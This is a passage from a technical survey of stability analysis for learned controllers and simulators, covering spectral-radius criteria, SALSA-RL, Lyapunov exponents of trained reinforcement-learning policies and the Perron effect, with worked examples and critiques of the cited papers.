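2. The remainder is at most c|d|² at every step, for every deviation d no longer than R.

Then every trajectory whose initial distance from the first one is less than both (1 − q)/(cK²) and R/K converges to it at a geometric rate. These starting states form a tube around the first trajectory.

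The proof keeps track of the remainders. As long as the deviation stays below some length δ, each remainder is at most cδ|d|. The later matrices carry that remainder forward and amplify it by at most K. Adding up the contributions of all earlier steps, with an inequality known as Gronwall's lemma, gives

|d(t)| ≤ K (q + Kcδ)ᵗ |d(0)|.

The factor in brackets is below 1 if δ is less than (1 − q)/(Kc), and the deviation never exceeds δ if it starts below δ/K. The final formula therefore has one factor of K from the growth of the initial deviation and another from the growth of the remainders. Castañeda and Robledo use the same argument in continuous time. They assume that the linear part decays like K e^(−αt) and that the derivative of the remainder stays below α/(4K²) everywhere, so their result holds for all starting states.

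A fixed point is a constant trajectory, so we can test the formula on the loop with 0.01x1². Here c is 0.01, and the best choice of q and K guarantees convergence from within about 0.001 of the origin. This estimate is reasonable, since the loop converged from 0.002 but not from 0.003. Without the entry 10, K is 1, q is 0.9, and the guaranteed distance is 10. The guaranteed distances differ by a factor of about 10,000, even though the two loops have the same spectral radius and remainder.

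The constants must hold at all times. A negative Lyapunov exponent is not enough, because it describes average decay along a trajectory, and the temporary growth could keep increasing at later steps. A trajectory that converges to a fixed point whose Jacobian has spectral radius below 1 satisfies the first condition, since the Jacobians along the trajectory approach the one at the fixed point. In an episode of limited length, any sequence of Jacobians satisfies this condition for a large enough K, so the useful check is whether the resulting tube is wider than the disturbances the system meets.

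### A spectral radius criterion for rollout collapse

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability*, use the spectral radius to explain why some learned simulators fail. Their networks predict the stress in a concrete target a moment after a projectile hits it, then take each prediction as the next input. Each network therefore acts repeatedly on its own output, as a closed loop does, although there is no policy. One existing design, the wavelet neural operator (WNO), diverged in every test, which Du and colleagues attribute to its unconstrained spectral radius.

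Their derivation starts from the time-varying approximation, in which the error at each step is the current Jacobian times the previous error, so the accumulated error depends on the product of all the Jacobians. They then replace this product with powers of one "effective average propagation matrix" and state that errors vanish if its spectral radius is below 1 and almost always diverge if it is above 1. That is correct for a fixed matrix, but they do not show that such a matrix exists or how to compute it. The ordinary average does not work. For D1 and D2 it has spectral radius 1.05, which would mean growth of 5% per step, but alternating the two matrices shrinks deviations by more than half per step. For N1 and N2 the average has spectral radius 1, but the true growth factor is 2.

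The step would be valid under an additional assumption:

- The rollout stays at a fixed point, so that the Jacobian never changes.
- The rollout is periodic, and the criterion uses the product over one period.
- The Jacobians change slowly enough for a theorem like Hill and Ilchmann's.

One could instead bound the products directly, as the tube theorem does, without relying on a single matrix. The derivation also omits the network's own error at each step, assuming sufficient training. That error is large here, with a relative one-step error of 0.73, when predicting zero stress everywhere would give a relative error of 1.

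The measurements by Du and colleagues do not support a strict criterion either. At one frame of one test case, the Jacobian of the WNO has spectral radius 1.64 and that of their own network 0.83, which is consistent with the WNO diverging and their network remaining stable. But across six test rollouts, their network's spectral radius averages about 1.05, and all six rollouts stay bounded over the 29 steps. They acknowledge that a measurement at a single point does not certify stability. They also plot transient growth, but they compute it from powers of the Jacobian at that one frame. Multiplying the Jacobians of all 29 steps would show how small errors grow in an actual rollout.

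Du and colleagues have a better argument for the linear part of their network, which spreads information between neighbouring points of the target. Its matrix also changes with every frame, but it is always symmetric with norm 1, so no product of these matrices can lengthen a vector. This argument relies on the norm at every step and needs no average matrix. It does not extend to the nonlinear layers around the linear part, and Du and colleagues say they rely on the test rollouts for the full network. In those rollouts, the relative error rises to 0.98 by the last step, so the predictions remain bounded but end up hardly better than predicting zero.

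## SALSA-RL: a spectral radius for a policy's actions

SALSA-RL (Stability Analysis in the Latent Space of Actions), which Li and Maulik posted in February 2025 and revised in April 2026, trains a policy that contains an explicit matrix for updating its own actions. The network outputs such a matrix at every state, and Li and Maulik use its spectral radius to judge whether control is steady or erratic there. Most of the earlier examples instead involve differentiating a network after training.

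### One step of the policy

Before training the policy, Li and Maulik train two small networks on actions from 1,500 episodes per task. An encoder turns an action into a list of numbers z, the latent vector, and a decoder turns z back into an action. In the lunar lander task, which has two actions, the mean squared error of encoding and then decoding stays below 0.000008 over the whole range of actions.

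The policy then repeats these steps:

1. Encode the previous action as z. At the start, the previous action counts as zero.
2. Pass the state s to a network that returns a square matrix A(s).
3. Update the latent vector to z' = (I + A(s))z, where I is the identity matrix.
4. Decode z' into the new action and clip it to the allowed range.
5. Carry out the action, then encode the clipped action for the next step.

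Written as one formula, the policy is

a = clip(Dec((I + A(s)) Enc(a_prev))).

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms train the matrix network, which returns A(s), while the encoder and decoder keep their pretrained weights. The encoder and the matrix network both end in a tanh function, so every number in an encoded action and every entry of A(s) lies between −1 and 1.

The abstract presents SALSA-RL as a way to assess pretrained agents, but the method uses a pretrained agent only to supply example actions for the encoder and decoder. The network that produces A(s) learns its own policy from reward, so the stability numbers describe that policy, not the pretrained agent.

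### Three diagnostics

The main diagnostic is the spectral radius of I + A(s) at one state. Li and Maulik call the policy locally stable there if the value is below 1 and locally unstable if it is above 1, and they treat nonzero imaginary parts of the eigenvalues as a sign of oscillation. They also map the spectral radius by taking the states along a trajectory, varying one state variable at a time over a range, and plotting the value at each combination, with a white line where it equals 1. This requires no further simulation and little computation, since a step of the policy takes about 0.36 milliseconds on a GPU with either 3 or 16 latent numbers.

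The other two diagnostics cover several steps. The Kreiss constant is meant to detect transient growth at states where the spectral radius is below 1. For repeating motion, Li and Maulik compute the Floquet multipliers of the matrices I + A(s) from one peak of the motion to the next. They convert these to Floquet exponents by taking logarithms and dividing by the number of steps, so a positive real part means growth. They acknowledge that stability under a changing sequence of matrices depends on the joint spectral radius, which they consider generally infeasible to compute here.

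### Results on five tasks

In the pendulum task, a motor at the pivot has to swing a rod upright and balance it. With three latent numbers, the spectral radius was above 1 during the swing and dropped below 1 once the rod was upright. In a separate 200-step run, Li and Maulik switched the motor off for the first 30 steps and the last 50. The spectral radius was above 1 in both periods and fell below 1 in between as the policy recovered control.

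That run is weaker evidence than it looks, because A(s) and its spectral radius depend only on the state. When the motor stops and the rod falls, the spectral radius takes the values the network gives for low positions, whether or not the policy is in control. The rod's angle would probably have separated the three periods just as well.

In the cart-pole task, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, the spectral radius stayed around 1 throughout successful balancing. Li and Maulik attribute this to the cart's constant corrections. Another possible explanation is that A was small. A policy that changes its action only a little at each step can do so with a small A, which gives I + A a spectral radius near 1 in any task.

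Li and Maulik trained a lunar lander to hover by replacing the usual reward with a penalty of 300 for crashing or touching the ground and a bonus of 0.2 for every step survived. They show four runs. In three, the lander moved from regions with a high spectral radius to regions with a lower one. In the fourth, it entered a highly unstable region and crashed at the last frame. Li and Maulik write that such spikes in instability appeared several steps before the lander visibly deviated and reliably predicted crashes. But they show only one crash and do not report how many steps of warning the spikes gave on average or how often spikes occurred in runs that ended well.

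The two-legged walker walked successfully even though its spectral radius was well above 1 for most of the episode. In the 2025 version, Li and Maulik called it stable because the real parts of its eigenvalues were mostly below 1. In the 2026 version, they use the spectral radius and call it locally unstable. The spectral radius is the right criterion for a system that advances in steps. For example, an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 2i has a real part of only 0.5 but an absolute value of 2.06.

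The largest task is Humanoid, a simulated body with 21 actions and 108 observations. The spectral radius often rose above 1 and fell back below it. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, earned an average return of 10,447. SALSA-RL earned 8,999 with 32 latent dimensions, 9,390 with 64 and 9,170 with 128. Li and Maulik describe these returns as comparable to PPO's, although they are 10% to 14% lower.

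A warning rule based on the threshold of 1 would go off during successful runs in all five tasks. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a common way to score failure detectors, in which any warning during a successful episode makes that episode a false alarm. By that count, the rule would have a very high false-alarm rate. A higher threshold, or a different one for each task, might do much better, but it would need testing on runs not used to choose it.

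### Comparison with changes in the action

A simpler measure of erratic control is the size of the change from one action to the next. Li and Maulik compared it with the spectral radius over one trajectory and found a correlation of 0.26. They argue that the spectral radius is smooth, whereas these changes are too noisy for a reliable threshold and would cause many false alarms.

A low correlation shows that the two measures differ, but not which predicts failure better, and Li and Maulik don't count false alarms for either. Some of the spectral radius's smoothness comes from its construction, because it is a continuous function of the state, and the state of a pendulum or a lander mostly changes gradually. Its smoothness is therefore not evidence that it predicts failure, since a measure can be smooth and carry no information about failure.

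SALSA-RL also argues that action differences are available only after the policy has acted, while A(s) can be computed at states the policy has never visited. But for any deterministic policy, one can also choose an unvisited state and a previous action, and compute how much the action would change. The matrix does add information when there are several actions, because it can show how a change in one affects another. At states far from the training data, though, both calculations rely on the network's extrapolation.

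### The limits that Li and Maulik state

Li and Maulik describe the spectral radius as a measure of how consistent and smooth the policy's decisions are. They say they do not analyse the full loop of agent and environment, and they do not present the measure as a guarantee about the physical system. They offer it as a complement to state-based analysis and warn that its values must be interpreted in context. A value above 1 may reflect a normal stride in the walker, small corrections in cart-pole, or an approaching crash in the lander.

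These limits are right, and they mean that a value below 1 is not a safety certificate. They also make the diagnostic harder to use, because someone has to know what good behaviour looks like in a task before deciding whether a high value is bad. Within these limits, the spectral radius of I + A(s) describes only how regular the policy's control is.

### What the reward leaves undetermined

Even this modest claim has a gap. Li and Maulik do not make the argument, but it follows from the paper's equations. The action depends on A only through the product (I + A)z, and the reward depends on A only through the actions. So if the policy always reaches some state with the same z, any two matrices that give the same product there lead to the same reward. This is another instance of the non-uniqueness of state-dependent factorisations.

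Suppose there are two latent numbers, z is (0.5, 0), and the best next value is (0.25, 0). Then

```
I + A = | 0.5  p |
        |  0   q |
```

works for every p and q. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and q, and the tanh limit allows q to be anything between 0 and 2. The spectral radius can therefore be anything from 0.5 to almost 2 without changing a single action along the trajectory.

A larger latent space leaves more freedom in the choice of matrix. The pendulum takes one number per step, its torque, while the matrix has 9 entries with three latent numbers and 256 with sixteen. The smallest Humanoid model has 1,024 entries for 21 actions. The decoder adds more freedom, because many latent vectors can decode to the same action.

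Training restricts the matrix more than this count suggests. Li and Maulik add random noise to the actions during training, so similar states occur after different previous actions and therefore with different z. The network also returns similar matrices at similar states, so what it learns at one state carries over to nearby states.

However, the variety in z helps only if the reward depends on how the policy responds to it. In a fully observed task such as the pendulum, the best action depends on the state alone. A perfect policy would choose the same torque whatever the previous torque had been, so the previous action would have no influence to grow or shrink. The reward would then not constrain the leftover eigenvalues of I + A, which would depend on incidental features of training, such as the network's starting weights.

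### Re-encoding and directions that no action takes

The latent space usually has more dimensions than the action space. The pendulum has a one-dimensional action and between 3 and 16 latent dimensions, so its encoded actions lie along a curve in the latent space. An eigenvector of I + A can point away from that curve, and its eigenvalue then describes the growth of a deviation that no change of action can produce.

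The policy re-encodes its action at every step. The decoder reduces z' to an action, the encoder turns that action back into a latent vector, and any part of z' that did not affect the action is lost. Li and Maulik point out that re-encoding stops errors from building up in the latent space. It also means that the policy does not repeatedly multiply a latent vector by I + A, which is the process whose growth the spectral radius describes.

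To find what the policy does carry out, let E be the derivative of the encoder and D the derivative of the decoder. With the state held fixed and the action inside its limits, a small change in the previous action changes the new action by

G = D(I + A)E.

G has one row and one column per action, so for the pendulum it is a single number however large the latent space is. It can differ from the spectral radius in both directions. Take an encoder that sends an action a to (a, 0) and a decoder that adds the two latent numbers together, so that decoding an encoded action returns it exactly. Consider two possible matrices:

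```
first:  I + A = | 0.5   0  |     second:  I + A = | 0.5   0  |
                |  0   1.9 |                      | 0.9  0.5 |
```

The first matrix has a spectral radius of 1.9, but each action is half the previous one, because the 1.9 multiplies only the second component, which is always zero in an encoded action. The second matrix has a spectral radius of 0.5, but the actions grow by 40% a step until clipping stops them. An action of 0.1 becomes (0.05, 0.09), which decodes to 0.14. This re-encodes to (0.14, 0) and becomes 0.196 at the next step. Without the decoding and re-encoding, repeated multiplication by the matrix would shrink every latent vector towards zero.

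The Floquet exponents have the same problem, since they come from plain products of the matrices I + A. In one experiment, Li and Maulik raised gravity from 10 to 15 and the rod's mass from 1.0 to 1.1, and the pendulum kept swinging in a bounded, repeating motion without reaching the top. They report an exponent of 0.96, which means that a deviation grows 2.6-fold per step, or about 200 million-fold in 20 steps. This growth is compatible with the bounded motion if the latent deviation disappears at every re-encoding, but then the exponent does not measure the stability of the swing.

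Re-encoding also weakens the paper's explanation that the lander crashes because unbounded latent growth makes the decoder flip between extreme actions. With three latent numbers, the limits on z and A keep every component of z' below 4 in absolute value, and re-encoding brings each one back below 1. A single update can still push an action to its limit, but growth over several steps has to pass through the actions, and G describes that growth better than the spectral radius of I + A.

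To analyse the closed loop, one would need G and more besides. The joint state consists of s and the previous action, and its Jacobian is

```
| S + BK   BG |
|   K      G  |
```

where S and B are the environment's derivatives with respect to the state and the action, and K is the policy's derivative with respect to the state. K depends on how A changes from one state to the next, which the eigenvalues of A at a single state do not reveal.

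### Two discrepancies in the formulas

Li and Maulik define their measure as the spectral radius of I + A, but their pseudocode and some figure captions use the spectral radius of A. The two measures can rank the same pair of matrices in opposite orders. If the latent state z is a single number, A = −0.9 has spectral radius 0.9, but I + A is 0.1, so z shrinks quickly. A = 0.1 has a smaller spectral radius, but I + A is 1.1, so z grows. Only the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues are the same for both matrices.

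The pendulum results suggest that at least some plots may show the spectral radius of A instead of I + A. Once the rod is upright and still, A(s) stays constant, and the real parts of the Floquet exponents are the logarithms of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of I + A. Li and Maulik report that all three exponents are 0, which means that I + A has a spectral radius of 1, apart from rounding. However, they report a value below 1 for the upright pendulum. The two results would agree if A were close to zero there and the plotted value were the spectral radius of A. Alternatively, the program may have found no peaks in the still pendulum. Its product of matrices would then have stayed at its starting value, the identity, and the exponents would be 0 by default.

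The other discrepancy is in the Kreiss constant. The standard definition from Mitchell, given earlier with z in place of ζ, multiplies |ζ| − 1 by the norm of (ζI − A)⁻¹. Li and Maulik's printed formula divides by that norm, in both the main text and the pseudocode. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* notes that the standard product tends to 1 as |ζ| grows. The norm therefore falls roughly as 1/|ζ|, so the printed quotient grows roughly as |ζ|² and has no largest value for any matrix.

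A program that computed the quotient as printed would therefore return a number that depends mainly on how far it searched. The 2025 version gives search limits of 1.5 for the pendulum that settled and 8 for the one that kept swinging. With three latent numbers and entries of A between −1 and 1, the quotient cannot exceed 2.25 under the first limit and must exceed 35 under the second. The low values that Li and Maulik report for the settled pendulum could therefore result from the narrower search, although the spikes during the swinging run would still reflect changes in the matrix. If the formula is a misprint and the program used the standard definition, this objection does not apply.

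### Experiments that would settle the question

The most direct test of whether the maps describe the policy is to train again from different random seeds and compare the results. The closest Li and Maulik come to this is retraining the pendulum policy with 3, 4, 8 and 16 latent numbers. In every case, the trajectory starts in a region of high values and ends in a calmer one. The maps differ more around the trajectory. In the 2025 version, which plots the real parts of the eigenvalues, the model with 8 latent numbers is stable everywhere, while the one with 16 has unstable regions. In the 2026 version, the larger models have symmetric stable regions, while the smaller ones are stable only on one side. Li and Maulik suggest that larger latent spaces describe stability more accurately, but they have no independent way to measure which map is right.

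Other work on interpreting networks gives reasons to run this check. *AtomEx* (2026) trained three models to imitate an image classifier, each with a fidelity above 97%. Yet when the models divided pictures of beagles into parts, only 73% of the pixels that two models both treated as evidence fell into matching parts, compared with 29% by chance. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), three seeds trained on the same data produced three different kinds of explanation pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the features found by sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable parts, often recur across seeds.

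Two seeds of SALSA-RL would also learn somewhat different policies, so their maps might differ because the policies do. A cleaner experiment would freeze one trained policy and train several new matrix networks to reproduce its actions, varying the previous action at each state. If all the networks reproduced the actions but gave different spectral radii, the maps would reflect the fitting process rather than the policy. G would be a useful check, since it should be similar across networks that closely match the policy's response to the previous action. The comparison would also need a chance baseline like the one in *AtomEx*, because maps that stay near 1 everywhere would match without showing anything about the policy.

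One could also try adding a training term that pushes the maps' spectral radius up or down while the actions stay the same. A related result suggests that a low radius need not be a good sign. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) trained six variants of a model that predicts an agent's surroundings, each with a different upper limit on the spectral radius. The variant with the smallest radius, 0.849, had the lowest error in the latent space but not in the observable predictions, probably because strong shrinking discarded useful information.

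Whether the spectral radius predicts failure is a separate question. Answering it would take many lander runs, including both crashes and successes, with one set used to choose the threshold and another to test it. Papers on monitors for robot policies already report the relevant figures. The monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the actions are uncertain, and it predicts 91% of failures. In simulation, *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful episodes under most conditions, and in 19% to 37% when several conditions drifted at once. In 48% of failing episodes on one set of tasks, its monitor raised an alarm in less time than the shortest successful run took.

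Tests of these alarms also need to account for elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites a case in which a simple counter of elapsed segments separated failures from successes perfectly, and a control for early exposure cut another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. Crashed landers stop flying sooner than successful ones, so a fair test would compare them over the same stretch of time. It would also include simple alternatives such as height, speed, tilt and the change in action. If the spectral radius of I + A gave earlier warnings than these at the same false-alarm rate, it would be useful for that network even if its values were partly arbitrary. The threshold would still need resetting after each retraining.

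## Lyapunov exponents: average growth rates measured in trained policies

A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which a tiny deviation grows or shrinks along a trajectory. It describes the whole loop of policy and environment, whereas the spectral radius in SALSA-RL describes a matrix inside the policy. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for trained policies and found that deviations grew exponentially in every walking and running task they tried.

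### From products of Jacobians to exponents

Let d(0) be a small deviation from a trajectory. After t steps, the time-varying linear approximation gives d(t) = J_{t−1}···J_1J_0 d(0), and the average growth rate per step is

(1/t) ln(|d(t)| / |d(0)|).

The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this rate as t tends to infinity. If the rate never settles, the exponent is the highest value it repeatedly approaches. The largest exponent over all initial deviations is λ1, and almost every deviation has this exponent. An exponent of 0.1 means average growth of about 10.5% per step.

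At a fixed point, λ1 is the logarithm of the spectral radius, so the trolley at the origin has λ1 = ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105. On a cycle, λ1 is the logarithm of the largest absolute value among the Floquet multipliers, divided by the period. Exponents become useful when the trajectory never repeats.

A system with n state variables has n exponents, one for each of n independent directions. Lengths grow at the rate λ1, areas at λ1 + λ2, and volumes at the sum of all the exponents, which equals the average logarithm of the Jacobian's determinant. The trolley's exponents at the origin are −0.105 and −0.693. They add up to −0.799, which is the logarithm of 0.45, the Jacobian's determinant there.

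A finite-time exponent averages growth over a fixed number of steps, so transient growth affects it. For the matrix M with eigenvalues 0.9 and an off-diagonal entry of 10, the fastest-growing deviation has an average rate of +0.37 over 10 steps and −0.096 over 1,000, and the limit is −0.105. The sign of a finite-time exponent can therefore depend on the horizon.

### The standard algorithm

Following one deviation for a thousand steps rarely works. A growing deviation leaves the range where the linear approximation holds, and a shrinking one disappears in rounding error. Different deviations also all turn towards the fastest-growing direction, which hides the smaller exponents. Benettin and colleagues published the usual remedy in 1980:

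1. Choose one small deviation per state variable, all perpendicular to each other.
2. Run the loop for a few steps from the original state and from each displaced state.
3. Make the new deviations perpendicular again. The first keeps its direction, the second loses its component along the first, and so on.
4. Record the logarithm of how much each deviation has grown, and rescale it to its original length.
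5. Repeat, then divide each total by the number of steps.

For the trolley's matrix, with a unit of position and a unit of velocity as the starting vectors, the logarithms at the first step are 0.005 and −0.803. Their averages over many steps approach −0.105 and −0.693.

### Which starting states share an exponent

Oseledets's multiplicative ergodic theorem of 1968 shows that the limits exist for almost every starting state drawn from a probability distribution that the loop leaves unchanged, provided the Jacobians are not too large on average. If the distribution is also ergodic, meaning that it does not split into separate parts that the loop never leaves, the exponents are the same for almost every starting state.

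"Almost every" allows exceptions. The logistic map s' = 4s(1 − s) has exponent ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for almost every start between 0 and 1, but a start at exactly 0 stays there, where the derivative is 4 and the exponent is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A loop with several attractors can also have different exponents on each. For example, a walking robot and a fallen one may be on different attractors, and averaging over starting states would then mix their exponents.

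Finite-time exponents vary even more between starting points. *Finite Time Lyapunov Exponent Analysis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Krishna, Brunton and Song, 2023) maps them for simulated vehicles steering through two rotating currents, which flowed at up to three times the vehicles' top speed in either direction. With controllers that plan ahead, narrow ridges of high values separated starting points that led to different routes. With a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a group of vehicles that started on a ridge soon spread apart, while a group that started beside it stayed together for longer.

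### Measurements on seven control tasks

Young and Pugeault describe their work as the first to use the full spectrum of exponents to measure chaos in trained deep policies on continuous control tasks. They trained policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions. They used seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Three were simple, with four state variables each: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four had 18 state variables each: standing, walking and running with a two-legged walker, and running with a "cheetah".

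For each task and algorithm, they trained three policies from different random seeds and computed the exponents from 20 starting states over 1,000 steps. They started the deviations at a length of 0.0001 and made them perpendicular to each other again every 10 steps.

The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ1, was negative for SAC and TD3 on the three simple tasks. For Dreamer V3, it was small but positive on those tasks, between 0.015 and 0.033. On the other four tasks, λ1 was positive for all three algorithms. With a controller that took no action, λ1 was 0 on every task, so the growth came from the policies' actions.

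In one demonstration, a SAC policy controlled the walker from starting positions that differed only by 0.0005 degrees in torso angle. The runs separated clearly after about 50 steps. An effect of this size is plausible given the exponent of 0.16 per step measured for Dreamer V3 on the same task. At that rate, a deviation grows about 3,200-fold in 50 steps, which turns 0.0005 degrees into 1.6 degrees.

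Such growth limits prediction, and better sensors help only a little. At a growth rate of 0.16 per step, making the initial measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the useful forecast by about 43 steps.

Young and Pugeault call a loop chaotic if λ1 is positive and the sum of the exponents is negative. These conditions indicate chaos only if there is also evidence that the motion stays bounded and does not sit at an unstable fixed point. For example, a linear loop with eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.5 meets both conditions, but its deviations grow without limit. The walkers' plotted trajectories stay bounded and keep moving, so it is reasonable to call their motion chaotic.

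The Dreamer V3 results on the simple tasks are harder to interpret. Dreamer V3 has a recurrent memory, but the listed state variables describe only the environment. The model also samples part of its internal state at random, so two runs with different random numbers can separate even if the loop doesn't amplify small differences.

### Training against the exponent

Young and Pugeault then added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. From each state, the learned model simulates three possible futures, and the penalty is the variance between them, summed over the simulated steps. This variance is only a proxy for the exponent because it also includes randomness in the model and the policy. It also depends on the derivatives of the learned model, which may be wrong.

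| Task | λ1, standard | λ1, penalised | Reward, standard | Reward, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

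The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on cart-pole swing-up. It stayed positive on every task except the point mass. Some of the changes may be too small to distinguish from chance with three seeds.

They also tested six of the tasks with random noise added to every observation. The penalised policies earned more reward than the standard ones on four tasks, and about the same on walker stand and cheetah run. The gains did not match the reductions in λ1. Walker stand had the largest reduction of the six but no clear gain in reward under noise, while swing-up gained even though its exponent had risen. The penalty seems to help with noise, but the table gives little reason to think it does so by lowering the exponent.

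Young and Pugeault (2026) take a more direct approach in *GIFT*. They record 1,000 steps of a trained policy from each of 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward. They then train the policy further, replacing the original reward with one for staying close to that run and moving along it.

For SAC policies, this lowered λ1 by a factor of 8 to 56 on six walker and humanoid tasks. The largest change was in humanoid walking, where λ1 fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034 while the reward rose from 920 to 940. All the exponents remained positive.

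On tasks like these, a negative λ1 may be impossible. The walker's state in the 2024 study includes its horizontal position. If the ground is flat and the policy does not observe that position, a walker moved forward by a centimetre makes exactly the same movements a centimetre further on. That deviation never shrinks, so λ1 cannot be below 0. A value of 0.0034 is close to 0, but it still means 30-fold growth over 1,000 steps.

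With *GIFT*, PPO's exponent fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks and rose on walker walk. These figures do not support Young and Pugeault's claim that *GIFT* lowers the exponent by about a factor of ten for both SAC and PPO. Their results also show that a low exponent is no sign of a competent policy. Before *GIFT*'s extra training, PPO earned only 28 points on humanoid walking, where SAC earned 920, but PPO's exponent was 0.0117 and SAC's was 0.1918. The PPO humanoid had probably fallen over, and a body lying on the ground is not very sensitive to small pushes.

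They attribute the chaos to rewards that leave some state variables unconstrained. This may be part of the cause, but SAC and Dreamer V3 policies trained on the same cart-pole rewards had exponents of opposite sign.

### Recurrent policies that settle into cycles

Li and colleagues' February 2026 study of recurrent policies seems to support the opposite conclusion. Besides the memory cycles described earlier, they measured finite-time exponents over 1,000 steps for agents in mazes and in the video game *Jumper*. The exponents clustered below zero for trained policies and were positive for randomly initialised networks.

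The two studies have the same horizon but differ in almost everything else. The maze is a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves, so a tiny change to the agent's memory usually leaves its move unchanged and the deviation in its position exactly zero. The walker has continuous joint angles and motor commands, so a tiny change in its state usually changes the next action and the next position.

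Resets also matter because any deviation in a maze agent's position disappears each time it goes back to the start. Li and colleagues also measured agents that had already settled into a routine, whereas Young and Pugeault began from the tasks' ordinary initial states and followed uninterrupted motion.

Li and colleagues also calculate the exponent differently. They run the loop twice from slightly different states and add up the logarithms of the ratios between successive distances. The intermediate distances cancel, so the sum depends only on the first and last distance, and the formula has no rescaling step. If a separation grows from one millionth to 1 and then stops growing because the states are bounded, the formula gives 0.014 per step over 1,000 steps, however fast the growth was. Its positive values are therefore not comparable with Young and Pugeault's.

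Li and colleagues explain the cycles by treating the repeated observations as a periodic input to the memory. If every update brings any two memories closer by at least a fixed factor, whatever the observation, then so does a full period of updates, and all memories converge to a single repeating sequence. This argument takes the observations as given, but in the real loop they depend on the agent's actions.

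They checked for this gap by starting a network from each of 100,000 random memory states and feeding it a recorded loop of observations. Most of the resulting stable cycles were "ghost orbits", in which the network chose actions that would not have produced those observations. Only a small fraction could sustain themselves in the maze.

So the studies do not contradict each other. A direct test would apply one algorithm to recurrent policies on the walker, with their memory included in the state. Li and colleagues leave open whether policies for continuous control without episodes settle into cycles, fixed points or chaos.

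### Growth that an average hides

Suppose a deviation grows exponentially at a rate of 0.5 per step for 10 steps and then shrinks at a rate of 0.08 per step for 190 steps. The average rate is (5 − 15.2)/200 = −0.051, which looks stable. But after the first 10 steps the deviation is e^5 ≈ 148 times its original size, so an initial deviation of 0.01 has grown to 1.48. The linear approximation may no longer describe the loop at that size.

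If the 190 shrinking steps come first, the average is the same and the deviation never exceeds its starting size, but a new disturbance that arrives just before the last 10 steps still grows 148-fold. Reporting both the long-run average and the highest finite-time exponent over short windows would show such bursts.

### The Perron effect

A nonlinear system can be unstable even if every Lyapunov exponent of its linear approximation is negative. *Lyapunov exponents sign inversions (Perron effects) and chaos* recounts the history. In 1892, Lyapunov proved that negative exponents imply asymptotic stability if the linear approximation is "regular". In 1930, Oskar Perron showed that this result can fail without regularity. In his two-variable example, the linear approximation has negative exponents, but almost all nearby solutions of the nonlinear system have positive ones.

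A version in discrete steps needs only simple arithmetic. Take the loop

```
next x = 0.9 x
next y = g y + x²
```

where g follows a timetable. From step T to step 2T it is 0.4, and from step 2T to step 4T it is 1.5, with T = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on. The linear approximation drops the x² term. In it, x shrinks by 10% a step. Over each full stage, y is multiplied by 0.4^T × 1.5^(2T), which is 0.9^T, so it shrinks too. The exponents are −0.105 and −0.035.

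If the nonlinear loop starts at x = 0.001 and y = 0, y is above 100,000 by step 256. During each shrinking period, the linear part of y falls by 60% a step, but x² falls by only 19% a step. By the end of the period, the x² term has made y much larger than the linear approximation predicts, and the growing period then multiplies y by 1.5^(2T). Because the growing periods get longer without limit, y eventually exceeds 100,000 for every nonzero starting value of x.

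Leonov (2008), in *Strange Attractors and Classical Stability Theory*, measures irregularity by comparing the sum of the exponents with the average logarithmic growth of volumes. In a regular system, the two agree in the long run. Here the sum is −0.14, but the average volume growth keeps oscillating between −0.14 and −0.58, which gives a coefficient of irregularity of 0.44. The coefficient uses the lower end of this range, but Leonov's printed definition of "regular" uses the upper end and would wrongly include this example. Later mathematicians proved that, for a quadratic remainder, the solution is still stable if λ1 plus this coefficient is negative. In this example the total is +0.41, so the condition is not met.

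The earlier theorem about a tube around a trajectory requires uniform decay. This condition also excludes the example, because the growth periods keep getting longer and no single constant bounds the growth during all of them.

Izobov and Il’in (2017) have since proved a stronger version in *Continual version of the Perron effect of change of values*. For any negative exponents of the linear part and any power of the distance from the origin, there is a two-variable system whose remainder is as small as that power near the origin, yet whose nonzero solutions all have positive exponents. Even in a linear system, an arbitrarily small change to the matrices can turn negative exponents positive, according to *Lyapunov spectra behavior for linear discrete-time systems under small perturbations* (2021). Conversely, *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular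 linearizations* (2014) warns that, without regularity, a positive largest exponent may not guarantee chaos.

Perron's effect is exceptional, because linear approximations at fixed points and along cycles are always regular. Under the conditions of Oseledets's theorem, so are those along almost every trajectory drawn from the unchanging distribution. But regularity depends on the infinite future, so 1,000 steps cannot establish it, and a negative measured exponent is evidence of stability rather than proof. Leonov adds that the effect can occur only at the edge of a set of solutions that are all stable to first approximation, so checking a neighbourhood of trajectories is much more informative than checking one.

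### Rough return surfaces

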